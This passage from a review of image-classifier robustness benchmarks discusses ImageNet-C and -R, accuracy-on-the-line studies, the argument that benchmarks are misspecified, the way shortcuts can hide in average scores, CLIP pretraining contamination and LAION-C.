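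The storefront results show that some natural shifts raise error much more than others. A ResNet-50's error is 27.2% on new pictures like those it was trained on, 28.6% on pictures from the older camera, 27.7% on pictures from 2017 and 56.7% on pictures from France. Hendrycks and colleagues could see no consistent sign of the camera or year in the pictures, whereas French shops have different architecture and designs. No augmentation lowered the French error by more than 1.3 points, and style transfer, which helped with renditions, raised it by 2.6 points.

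Their remaining dataset, DeepFashion Remixed, varies the size, angle and zoom of clothes in photos, and how much of them is hidden. A ResNet-50's average precision fell from 77.6 on unshifted photos to 55.1 on shifted ones. Extra pretraining raised both scores by 3.2 points, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

No method helped on every dataset. Larger networks and varied augmentation helped with corruptions, real blur and renditions, but did little for the clothing images. Extra pretraining helped with synthetic and real blur but barely helped with renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several shifts, and testing ImageNet networks on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

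The two papers' findings conflict less than their abstracts suggest. When Taori and colleagues applied their measure to ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. This augmentation changes textures and fine detail, as do blur and painting. Switching to ImageNet-V2 or to images from France changes neither. A synthetic test probably predicts performance well under natural shifts that alter the same image properties.

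This gives some support for using ImageNet-C alongside PACS or DomainNet to test how models handle poor image quality, but much less for treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness.

### Accuracy on the line

If accuracy on ordinary test images predicts accuracy under shift, as the straight lines in Taori and colleagues' plots suggest, researchers may not need a special test of robustness and could simply pick the network with the best ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how widely this relationship holds, using more than 3,000 trained networks and simpler classifiers. It applied Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, to both accuracies, which has much the same effect as the logarithmic rescaling above. R² is 1 if every classifier lies exactly on the line.

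| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from another source | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New camera traps | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

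On CIFAR-10, changing the size of the network, the length of training or the number of training images only moved classifiers along the line. Even old techniques such as nearest-neighbour classification lay on it.

A line of this kind means that the drop in accuracy is predictable, and that a network with higher ordinary accuracy will usually have higher accuracy under the shift too. The drop can still be large. FMoW has one of the best fits in the table, yet accuracy in its worst region is far lower on the later images.

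Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines appear. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each image is a point in d dimensions, scattered around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ to γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖) before the shift, and putting the new values into the same formula gives

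Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The last bracket is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so this term is close to zero and all linear classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a classifier with 90% accuracy before the shift drops to about 82% after it, and one with 99% drops to about 95%.

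The argument depends on Δ being unrelated to what the classifier has learned. If the classifier recognises cows by the grass around them and the shift puts cows on sand, the shift points in the opposite direction to θ, and the last term can be large and negative.

### Where the line breaks down

Camelyon17, the set of tissue slides from five hospitals, shows no linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new hospital. Among networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship, although strong augmentation reduced the spread.

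In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied many more shifts, including those in the domain generalisation benchmarks. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets, using one dataset in each pair for training images and the other for the shifted test, and found four patterns.

| Pattern | Example of a pair | What happens |
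|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clipart and sketches in DomainNet | Networks with higher ordinary accuracy do better under shift |
| Vertical line | Sketches and photos in PACS | Ordinary accuracy is nearly the same for all, shifted accuracy is not |
| Horizontal line | Infographics and Quick Draw in DomainNet | Every network fails under shift |
| No trend | Two camera locations in Terra Incognita | Ordinary accuracy says little about shifted accuracy |

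The vertical pattern is a problem for training-domain validation, the usual way of choosing hyperparameters on PACS. If nearly every network scores close to 100% on images from its training domain, researchers can't use those scores to tell which one will do best on a new domain.

Wenzel and colleagues also compared how well several scores predict accuracy under shift. Among scores that need only the original dataset, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor, and accuracy on artificially corrupted copies added little to it. Accuracy on the corrupted copies was more informative for networks trained on sketches, clipart or simulated scenes and tested on real photos than for networks trained on real photos and tested on those other image types.

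The best predictor was accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task, which added considerable predictive power beyond ordinary accuracy. This is the strongest evidence for tests like PACS, because it suggests that models that do well on one unfamiliar domain tend to do well on another. But the domains in each comparison came from the same task, with the same classes and often the same collectors, so the result doesn't show that accuracy on sketches predicts accuracy at a new hospital.

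Higher ordinary accuracy did not systematically go with lower shifted accuracy in any of the 172 pairs. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that maximising ordinary accuracy is still a good strategy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) does report an inverse relationship on several datasets. It points out that in such cases, anyone who selects networks by ordinary accuracy will miss those with the highest shifted accuracy and is unlikely to notice the inverse relationship.

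### The argument that the benchmarks are misspecified

Miller and colleagues treat accuracy on the line as encouraging, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, treat it as a sign of a flawed benchmark. Many domain generalisation methods aim to stop a classifier from relying on spurious correlations, links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. Relying on them should raise ordinary accuracy and lower shifted accuracy. If the two accuracies rise together across many networks, this reliance probably does not lower accuracy on the benchmark's shifted test data.

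Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses cows on grass and camels on sand to illustrate the problem. Suppose 90% of the animals in the training photos stand on their usual background. A network that uses only the background is right on 90% of those photos, while one that uses only the animal's shape is right 80% of the time, whatever the background.

| Share of test animals on their usual background | Background network (%) | Shape network (%) |
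|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90 | 80 |
| 85% | 85 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 80 |
| 10% | 10 | 80 |

A test set at 85% is shifted, but the background network still ranks first on it. The test exposes the shortcut only when the share falls below 80%. This matches the condition in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that the misleading correlation must either reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

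Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, still show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious correlations. They suggest that future benchmarks look for events that break a correlation naturally, such as a pandemic.

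Stanford HAI describes a network trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube as treatment, and the network learned to detect the tube. If the test X-rays come from another hospital that also treats patients before X-raying them, the network will score well on the test but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Other work supports this diagnosis of the standard image benchmarks. OoD-Bench found almost no correlation shift in PACS, OfficeHome or DomainNet. *Spawrious* (2023) introduces a benchmark with deliberate spurious correlations and notes that the DomainBed sets other than Colored MNIST do not focus on such correlations. In question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, 2025) found that some shifted datasets revealed models'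 reliance on known shortcuts less well than an ordinary test set did, partly because the shifted data contained the same shortcuts.

The lack of correlation shift may be one reason so few methods beat ERM. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a related explanation, that methods for removing spurious correlations are better suited to datasets with simple, strongly shifting cues, such as the colours in Colored MNIST, than to datasets with the subtle shifts typical of DomainBed. Even in the paper's Colored MNIST experiment, IRM beat ERM by only 3 points with 500 training images and 1 point with 2,000.

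The argument has two limits. First, it concerns only one use of a benchmark. A test on sketches can be a poor test of reliance on background but a good test of whether a network recognises sketches. Second, although accuracy on the line suggests that relying on shortcuts does not lower accuracy on a dataset, the absence of a line is weak evidence that it does. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. Choosing benchmarks simply because they lack a line, one of the recommendations Stanford HAI reports, could therefore favour noisy datasets.

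### Failures hidden in the average

A later paper with the same first author qualifies the claim that the standard datasets lack harmful correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that relying on shortcuts does hurt performance on some of the images in these datasets, but that averaging over all images hides the effect.

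They trained between 710 and 4,200 networks per dataset and recorded which test images each network got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of a given size on which shifted accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with ordinary accuracy. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

| Shifted test data | Images | Largest subset | Share |
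|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita, one location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is 0.89 on all the Terra Incognita test photos, but −0.77 on a chosen subset of 1,000. Many photos in the subset show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras at night. The photos left out include daylight shots of bobcats in the middle of the frame, which resemble the training photos. In the X-ray data, networks with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with some conditions, such as those affecting the lining of the lungs.

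Because a search over thousands of images may always find some odd subset, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of networks and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled images alone do not explain the negative values. However, the researchers did not check the subsets on new images, and a negative correlation does not itself show which feature causes it.

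PACS has by far the smallest subset, so a higher score on its sketches rarely indicates a harmful shortcut. This is reassuring about PACS scores, but it also gives PACS little use as a test of methods that remove shortcuts. The X-ray result is much more worrying, because the overall correlation is 0.86 and a hospital that chooses the network with the best average could get a worse one for most of its patients.

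### ImageNet progress on applied and worldwide data

All of these comparisons use test sets built for research. A more direct check is whether years of progress on a benchmark have improved performance on tasks that people need done.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested networks with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% on six practical datasets, including camera-trap and satellite images. On several of these, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better. For some tasks, data augmentation improved results where newer architectures did not. Earlier work by Kornblith and others had found that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on a range of other image classification tasks after fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues suspect that the choice of datasets matters, and distinguish data collected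 to solve a real problem from images gathered from the web to compare models.

This differs from robustness to an unseen domain, because the networks could train on each new task. But if ImageNet accuracy is an unreliable guide even with that training, accuracy on a benchmark of web pictures such as DomainNet may well be unreliable too.

Average progress can also mislead about performance across regions. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) used two large collections of photos taken by members of the public around the world. Advances on ImageNet brought 2.5 times as much progress on the standard robustness benchmarks as on geographic generalisation. Differences in accuracy between regions were also nearly three times as large in the best networks. These differences can grow even when a network improves in every region, if it improves most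 where it was already good.

Together with the French storefronts, this is good evidence that a change of place is a separate problem from a change of style or image quality. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet have no domains that differ by place, so their scores could easily rise without any improvement in the regions where a classifier does worst.

These studies compare results on deployment-like data with ImageNet accuracy or corruption scores, or compare one domain of a benchmark with another. None tests whether networks with higher averages on the four standard benchmarks work better in an actual product, clinic or wildlife survey. Most of the networks date from 2022 or earlier, and the lines fitted to them may not hold for the much larger backbones in use now.

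*ODP Bench* (2025) compared methods for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new images without labels. Most work well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. Labelling a few hundred images from the new hospital or country is likely to be more informative than these estimates or benchmark scores. With 400 labelled images chosen at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points.

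## What the benchmarks test in models pretrained on the web

A backbone may have been pretrained on images from a domain that a benchmark treats as unseen. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, where sketches, clipart, paintings and blurry photos are common. Deleting every copy of the PACS sketches from such a collection would leave millions of other drawings, so sketches would still not be an unseen domain for CLIP. Researchers call this domain contamination, to distinguish it from the presence of the test images in the pretraining data.

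The problem began on a smaller scale with ImageNet, whose photos resemble the photographic domains in all four benchmarks.

### Leakage from ImageNet

Yu and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing linear probing with fine-tuning. Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so its accuracy depends more on pretraining. If accuracy on a held-out domain comes mainly from what a network learns in the training domains, fine-tuning should do better.

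With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's images and labels, fine-tuning did much better than linear probing on PACS (85.3% against 67.3%) and slightly better on VLCS (77.1% against 76.0%), but linear probing did better on OfficeHome (67.9% against 65.5%).

They then measured how much the held-out domains resemble ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). For two sets of images A and B it is

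FID = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + trace(C_A + C_B − 2(C_A C_B)^½),

where μ and C are the mean and covariance of a network's features for each set. A low value means that the sets look alike to that network.

| Domain left out | FID from ImageNet | Linear probing (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, Real-World | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 | 4.0 |
| OfficeHome, Art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 2.9 |
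| OfficeHome, Product | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 | 3.8 |
| OfficeHome, Clipart | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 | −0.8 |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 | −14.3 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 | −26.6 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 | −31.2 |

The closer a domain is to ImageNet, the better linear probing does by comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.96 over these seven domains. Yu and colleagues interpret this as leakage. If the held-out domain resembles ImageNet, the network can already recognise its images, so the score is weak evidence of generalisation from the training domains.

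The pattern could have other causes. OfficeHome has far fewer images per class than PACS, so fine-tuning has much less to learn from, but that can't explain the trend within PACS. Fine-tuning can also distort good pretrained features by adapting them to the training domains, as Yu and colleagues note, citing earlier theoretical work. This explanation is compatible with leakage, because the distortion matters only if the pretrained features suit the held-out domain.

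*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* lists 86.2% for linear probing on PACS, also with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. This is 19 points above the earlier figure and about equal to fine-tuning. Different ImageNet weights or a different way of training the final layer might explain the gap. Until the cause is known, the large negative numbers in the last column are uncertain.

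To reduce leakage, Yu and colleagues propose starting from self-supervised weights, which are trained without labels. On OfficeHome, a ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 weights scored 43.4% with linear probing and 57.3% with fine-tuning, so linear probing lost its advantage. The same happened with a vision transformer. This reversal may not indicate reduced leakage, because it would also occur if self-supervised features were simply harder for a single layer to use. With SimCLR-v2 weights, linear probing scored only 7.5% on OfficeHome, while fine-tuning scored 53.8%.

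They also ranked ten methods on networks trained from scratch, which rules out leakage from pretraining. This ranking correlated at 0.58 with the MoCo-v2 ranking and at 0.26 with the usual one. The difference is in the expected direction, but with only ten methods, neither correlation is clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Scores with CLIP

CLIP can classify images without any training on a benchmark, which is called zero-shot classification, by comparing each image with a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a dog". All scores in the table are for the same medium-sized CLIP vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The first three columns of scores come from *SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026). The last comes from *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, whose method scored highest on all five sets among the CLIP methods compared in that paper.

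| Benchmark | Zero-shot (%) | Plain fine-tuning (%) | SHED (%) | Text-anchored method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.2 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| VLCS | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| OfficeHome | 82.0 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 93.2 |
| DomainNet | 57.5 | 59.9 | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 33.4 | 60.9 | 62.5 | 75.1 |

Plain fine-tuning on the training domains changes CLIP's accuracy on the four standard benchmarks by between −0.1 and 2.4 points, so CLIP reaches almost all of its fine-tuned accuracy without training on any of their images. On Terra Incognita, fine-tuning adds 27.5 points, probably because the web has few infrared photos of half-hidden animals taken by automatic cameras.

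PACS has little room left to measure improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.6% for a linear probe on a large CLIP transformer, and *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.5% for a large CLIP transformer without further training. Training on about 7,500 labelled images from three domains therefore seems to add about 0.1 percentage points. At 98.6%, roughly 140 of the 9,991 images count as errors, and some of those could be mislabelled.

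Such benchmarks are also easy, Zhu and colleagues argue, because one classifier can suit every domain, so adding information about an image's domain should not, in principle, improve accuracy. When they added a short description of the style to the input, accuracy on PACS rose by 1.6 points with a small DINOv3 network and not at all with the large CLIP transformer. Domain information helps most when the right answer depends on the domain. In their experiment on how different people rate a sentence's sentiment, adding each rater's profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%.

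VLCS behaves differently from the other sets. Chen and colleagues found that moving from the medium CLIP transformer to the large one raised zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet from 57.5% to 64.0% but lowered it on VLCS from 82.8% to 82.4%. This may be because VLCS gives each photo a single label, and even a better network can't predict which object in a crowded scene the labeller chose. The 89.0% in the table is well above the zero-shot score, so a network may learn some of these labelling habits by training on the other three collections.

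Zero-shot scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues replaced the usual prompt with "A random style of a [class]", the medium transformer's accuracy on VLCS fell by 12.5 points. The text-anchored paper reports 49.7% for zero-shot CLIP on DomainNet, almost eight points below the figure in the table. That difference is larger than SHED's gain over zero-shot CLIP.

Contamination does not explain every recent gain. The text-anchored method gives each class a fixed target, which is CLIP's features for the text "a photo of a [class]". Training pulls each image's features towards the target for its class and away from the other targets. An extra term rewards a long average feature vector for each class in a batch. Every image's vector has length 1, so the average is nearly that long only if the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The term therefore draws photos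 and sketches of dogs together. Without this term, accuracy on OfficeHome falls from 93.2% to 85.9%.

The same method brought a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to 96.9% on PACS and 58.3% on DomainNet. Its targets came from CLIP, which could have passed on information from web images, but on OfficeHome the method worked just as well with targets from language models trained only on text. The ResNet-50 also scored 95.7% on NICO++, where Zhang and colleagues had obtained 89.3% from a network trained on the test domains. They intended their figure as a ceiling, so either it was too low or the two set-ups differ in some important way.

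### CLIP retrained without drawings

The scores above are consistent with two explanations of CLIP's success on drawings. CLIP may have learned about objects well enough from varied photos to recognise them in any style, or it may have learned from drawings directly. An earlier study removed from a web collection the images that closely resembled the test images, and found that CLIP trained on the rest still did well. But most other drawings remained in the collection, so CLIP could still have learned from them.

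Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the drawings as a category. They worked with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, since CLIP's own training set is private. After removing near-duplicates they had about 200 million images, and they proceeded as follows:

1. They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand as photos, renditions or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture. An image with fine, realistic texture counted as a photo and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition.
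2. They fine-tuned a CLIP network on 13,000 of the labelled images to recognise photos, and set its threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set really were photos. At this threshold it found only 41% of the photos there, but a purer collection mattered more than a larger one. For renditions they used a separate classifier with the same precision.
3. They applied the classifiers to the whole collection, which gave them 57 million photos (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition).
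4. They used the same classifiers to clean the test sets, so that tests on renditions contained only renditions.
5. They trained new CLIP models from scratch on the photos alone, on mixtures, and on random web images, with the same number of images each time.

At least 7.9% of the web images were renditions by the strict thresholds, and 13.9% by a looser estimate. The same estimates for ImageNet are 0.4% and 1.2%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with and without its few renditions and found no significant difference. Sketches are therefore still a fairly new domain for a network pretrained on ImageNet, but web pretraining data includes millions of them.

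The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests. The renditions come from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes) and every DomainNet domain except photos.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photos (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photos, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photos, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
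| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP is trained only on photos, it loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions, while its accuracy on photos is slightly higher. Its effective robustness on photos from new sources matches that of other CLIP models, but on renditions it falls to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet.

This is strong evidence that CLIP's success on drawings comes largely from the drawings in its training data. That isn't the whole explanation, because 17.8% is far better than guessing on tests with hundreds of classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photos needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so training on photos does help a network recognise drawings.

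The experiment did not control which objects appear in the two collections. If the web has more drawings than photos of some classes, removing the drawings also removes much of what CLIP could learn about those classes in any style. The nearly equal scores on photos suggest that this effect is small, but they don't rule it out. The models are also much weaker than the released CLIP, with a small transformer and a seventh of the data. On most rendition sets, the photo-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on random web images. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, which is the main reason to expect the result to hold at larger scales.

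### Photos among DomainNet's drawings

To check the test sets, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each DomainNet domain by hand.

| DomainNet domain | Photos | Ambiguous | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 48 | 19 | 933 |
| Infographics | 134 | 146 | 720 |
| Paintings | 101 | 104 | 795 |
| Quick Draw | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Photos | 836 | 53 | 111 |
| Sketches | 24 | 34 | 942 |

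A tenth of the images in DomainNet's painting domain are photos. The infographic domain is a special case, because the labelling rules count an infographic with a photographed object as a photo, even though such an image fits that domain. The photo domain also contains renditions. If they make up 11% of it, there are about 19,000 of them, nearly twice as many images as in all of PACS. In that case, a researcher who holds out DomainNet's paintings and trains on its photos is already training on some paintings.

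Stray photos in the rendition tests make generalisation look better than it is. The CLIP model trained only on photos scored 22.0% on the original tests and 17.8% after cleaning, while the model trained on random web images lost about one percentage point. Cleaning also removed many ambiguous images, so the stray photos may not account for all of the four-point drop.

### LAION-C

Blur, noise and compression are just as common on the web as drawings, so ImageNet-C has the same problem. *LAION-C* instead uses six distortions, each at five levels of intensity, that are intended to be rare even in a web-scale collection. It acknowledges that such distortions have to be "highly artificial".

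The images come from ImageNet's validation set, with 285 of its classes merged into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. Each class has 273 photos, and distorting them produces about 131,000 images in all.

Three kinds of evidence suggest that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. Searching the LAION collection for terms such as "blur" easily turns up pictures like those in ImageNet-C. The FID from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also perform worse on LAION-C, but this is the weakest evidence because a distortion can lower performance simply by destroying information.

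The designers fine-tuned one CLIP model on ImageNet photos with these same distortions to check that the images keep enough information to be classified. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, so most of the images are recognisable in principle.

The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person viewed 600 images for 2.5 seconds each and had two seconds after each image to choose a class. People received a small bonus for high accuracy. The table compares the human participants with EVA-G, a very large vision transformer that had the best overall score.

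| Distortion | What it does | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | EVA-G (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photo of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Glitch | Shifts parts of the image and its colour channels | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the photo in short coloured strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
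| Geometric shapes | Covers the photo with overlapping shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers the photo with small pieces of other photos | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Average | | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

The best models match or beat the best people overall, unlike earlier models on earlier distortions. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 54.1%, also above the average person. But EVA-G's lead over the best people comes entirely from three of the six distortions. On the other three (mosaics, glitches and vertical lines), the best people beat EVA-G and roughly tied with the strongest model on each. The "best person" score is also a composite, because each participant apparently saw only two distortions.

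At the highest intensity, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and *LAION-C* suggests that models identify it from what remains visible around it. A high score on these two distortions may therefore partly reflect the same reliance on background that makes classifiers fail elsewhere. The models' mistakes were also quite unlike people's. Agreement between models and people was at most about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 means that their failures overlap no more than expected by chance.

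It is less clear whether LAION-C changes the choice of model. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66, so they put about 83% of all pairs of models in the same order. ImageNet-C still ranks these models much as LAION-C does, even though it may no longer present anything new to them.

### A harder test for CLIP

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* notes that the domains within each standard benchmark cluster together in a network's features. To test models on more novel data, it uses real images from a wider range of datasets. It proposes fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet alone and testing it on 33 other datasets, most of which have different classes.

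Each dataset's score for distance from ImageNet is the average of two measures. The first is how unusual the images are according to a network calibrated on ImageNet. The second is the total probability that CLIP assigns to the dataset's own class names when ImageNet's class names are also options. The further a dataset is from ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helps, with a correlation of −0.76, and on the most distant datasets CLIP does worse after full fine-tuning than before.

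However, the text part alone has a correlation of −0.61, and the image part alone only −0.10, so unfamiliar classes seem to matter much more here than unfamiliar-looking pictures. This makes the proposal a good test of whether fine-tuning damages CLIP's general knowledge, but PACS and DomainNet test something different, because the pictures change while the classes stay the same.

The paper also tries to make CLIP forget a domain, which takes much less computation than retraining it. It trains the image encoder until a classifier has difficulty distinguishing DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve CLIP's other knowledge. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.0% on clipart and from 57.9% to 45.5% on sketches. It also fell from 80.5% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photos, and by 5.6 points on average over the 33 other datasets. The procedure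 therefore removed some of CLIP's other knowledge along with some of its knowledge of drawings. Retraining without drawings had a much larger and more specific effect.

After this forgetting step, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with several methods. MIRO, which keeps the features close to their pretrained state, reached 74.1% on ImageNet but only 33.2% on the renditions in ImageNet-R, where ordinary fine-tuning reached 52.6%. This fits the suspicion that some methods do well on standard benchmarks by preserving what CLIP already knows about the test domain. But MIRO also classifies images with a new final layer instead of comparing them with text as CLIP does, which could account for part of the gap.

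The paper's own method, CLIP-DCA, scored 62.2% on ImageNet-R. It trains on 4,096 pictures in 512 styles generated by Stable Diffusion 3, which learned from web images. Those pictures may have restored some of the knowledge that the forgetting step removed.

### Whether it matters if the domain was new

Someone who needs a classifier for sketches may not care whether CLIP's accuracy comes from having seen millions of sketches. Yu and colleagues accept this point, and recommend the strongest available weights to anyone who only wants high accuracy on the test domain. If a user's domain is known and common on the web, a contaminated score is good evidence of how well a model will do there, and PACS or DomainNet may be a better guide than any test designed to be unfamiliar.

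The reply works less well for users whose images are rare on the web, such as a hospital with a new scanner or a company with a new type of sensor. A network that scored 96% zero-shot on PACS scored only 33% on Terra Incognita. Unfamiliar surroundings, poor image quality and unfamiliar species names probably all contribute to the low score, and none of these problems could have been predicted from the PACS score.

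Contamination matters even more to researchers who compare training methods. They want to know whether a method helps a network apply what it learned in some domains to another. If the backbone already learned the held-out domain during pretraining, a method can outperform others just by changing the backbone less, and that advantage may disappear on a domain absent from pretraining.

LAION-C avoids contamination, but its distortions are unrealistic. Ordinary cameras don't produce mosaics of other photos, for example, so users have little direct reason to care about accuracy on them. The benchmark is intended as a proxy for unexpected inputs in general. Research on natural shifts gives some reason to doubt that it works as one, because synthetic tests have predicted performance mainly where the real images changed in similar ways. Geometric shapes and stickers roughly correspond to partly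 hidden objects, but glitches and mosaics have hardly any real counterpart. The case for LAION-C would be much stronger with evidence that models with high scores on it also do better on, say, photos from a new kind of camera.

Removing a domain from the training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, allows a realistic test on real drawings, but it takes a lot of compute. Their 28 or so models took about 8,000 GPU-hours, and all of them are far too weak to deploy. The method is better suited to studying how networks generalise than to choosing a product.

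Another option is to test on realistic images that are unlikely to be on the web, such as tissue slides from a hospital's private archive. These can be both new to the network and relevant to a user. But when a developer keeps the pretraining data private, as with CLIP, outsiders can't confirm that a domain is absent from it and can only judge how likely it is that similar images were online.
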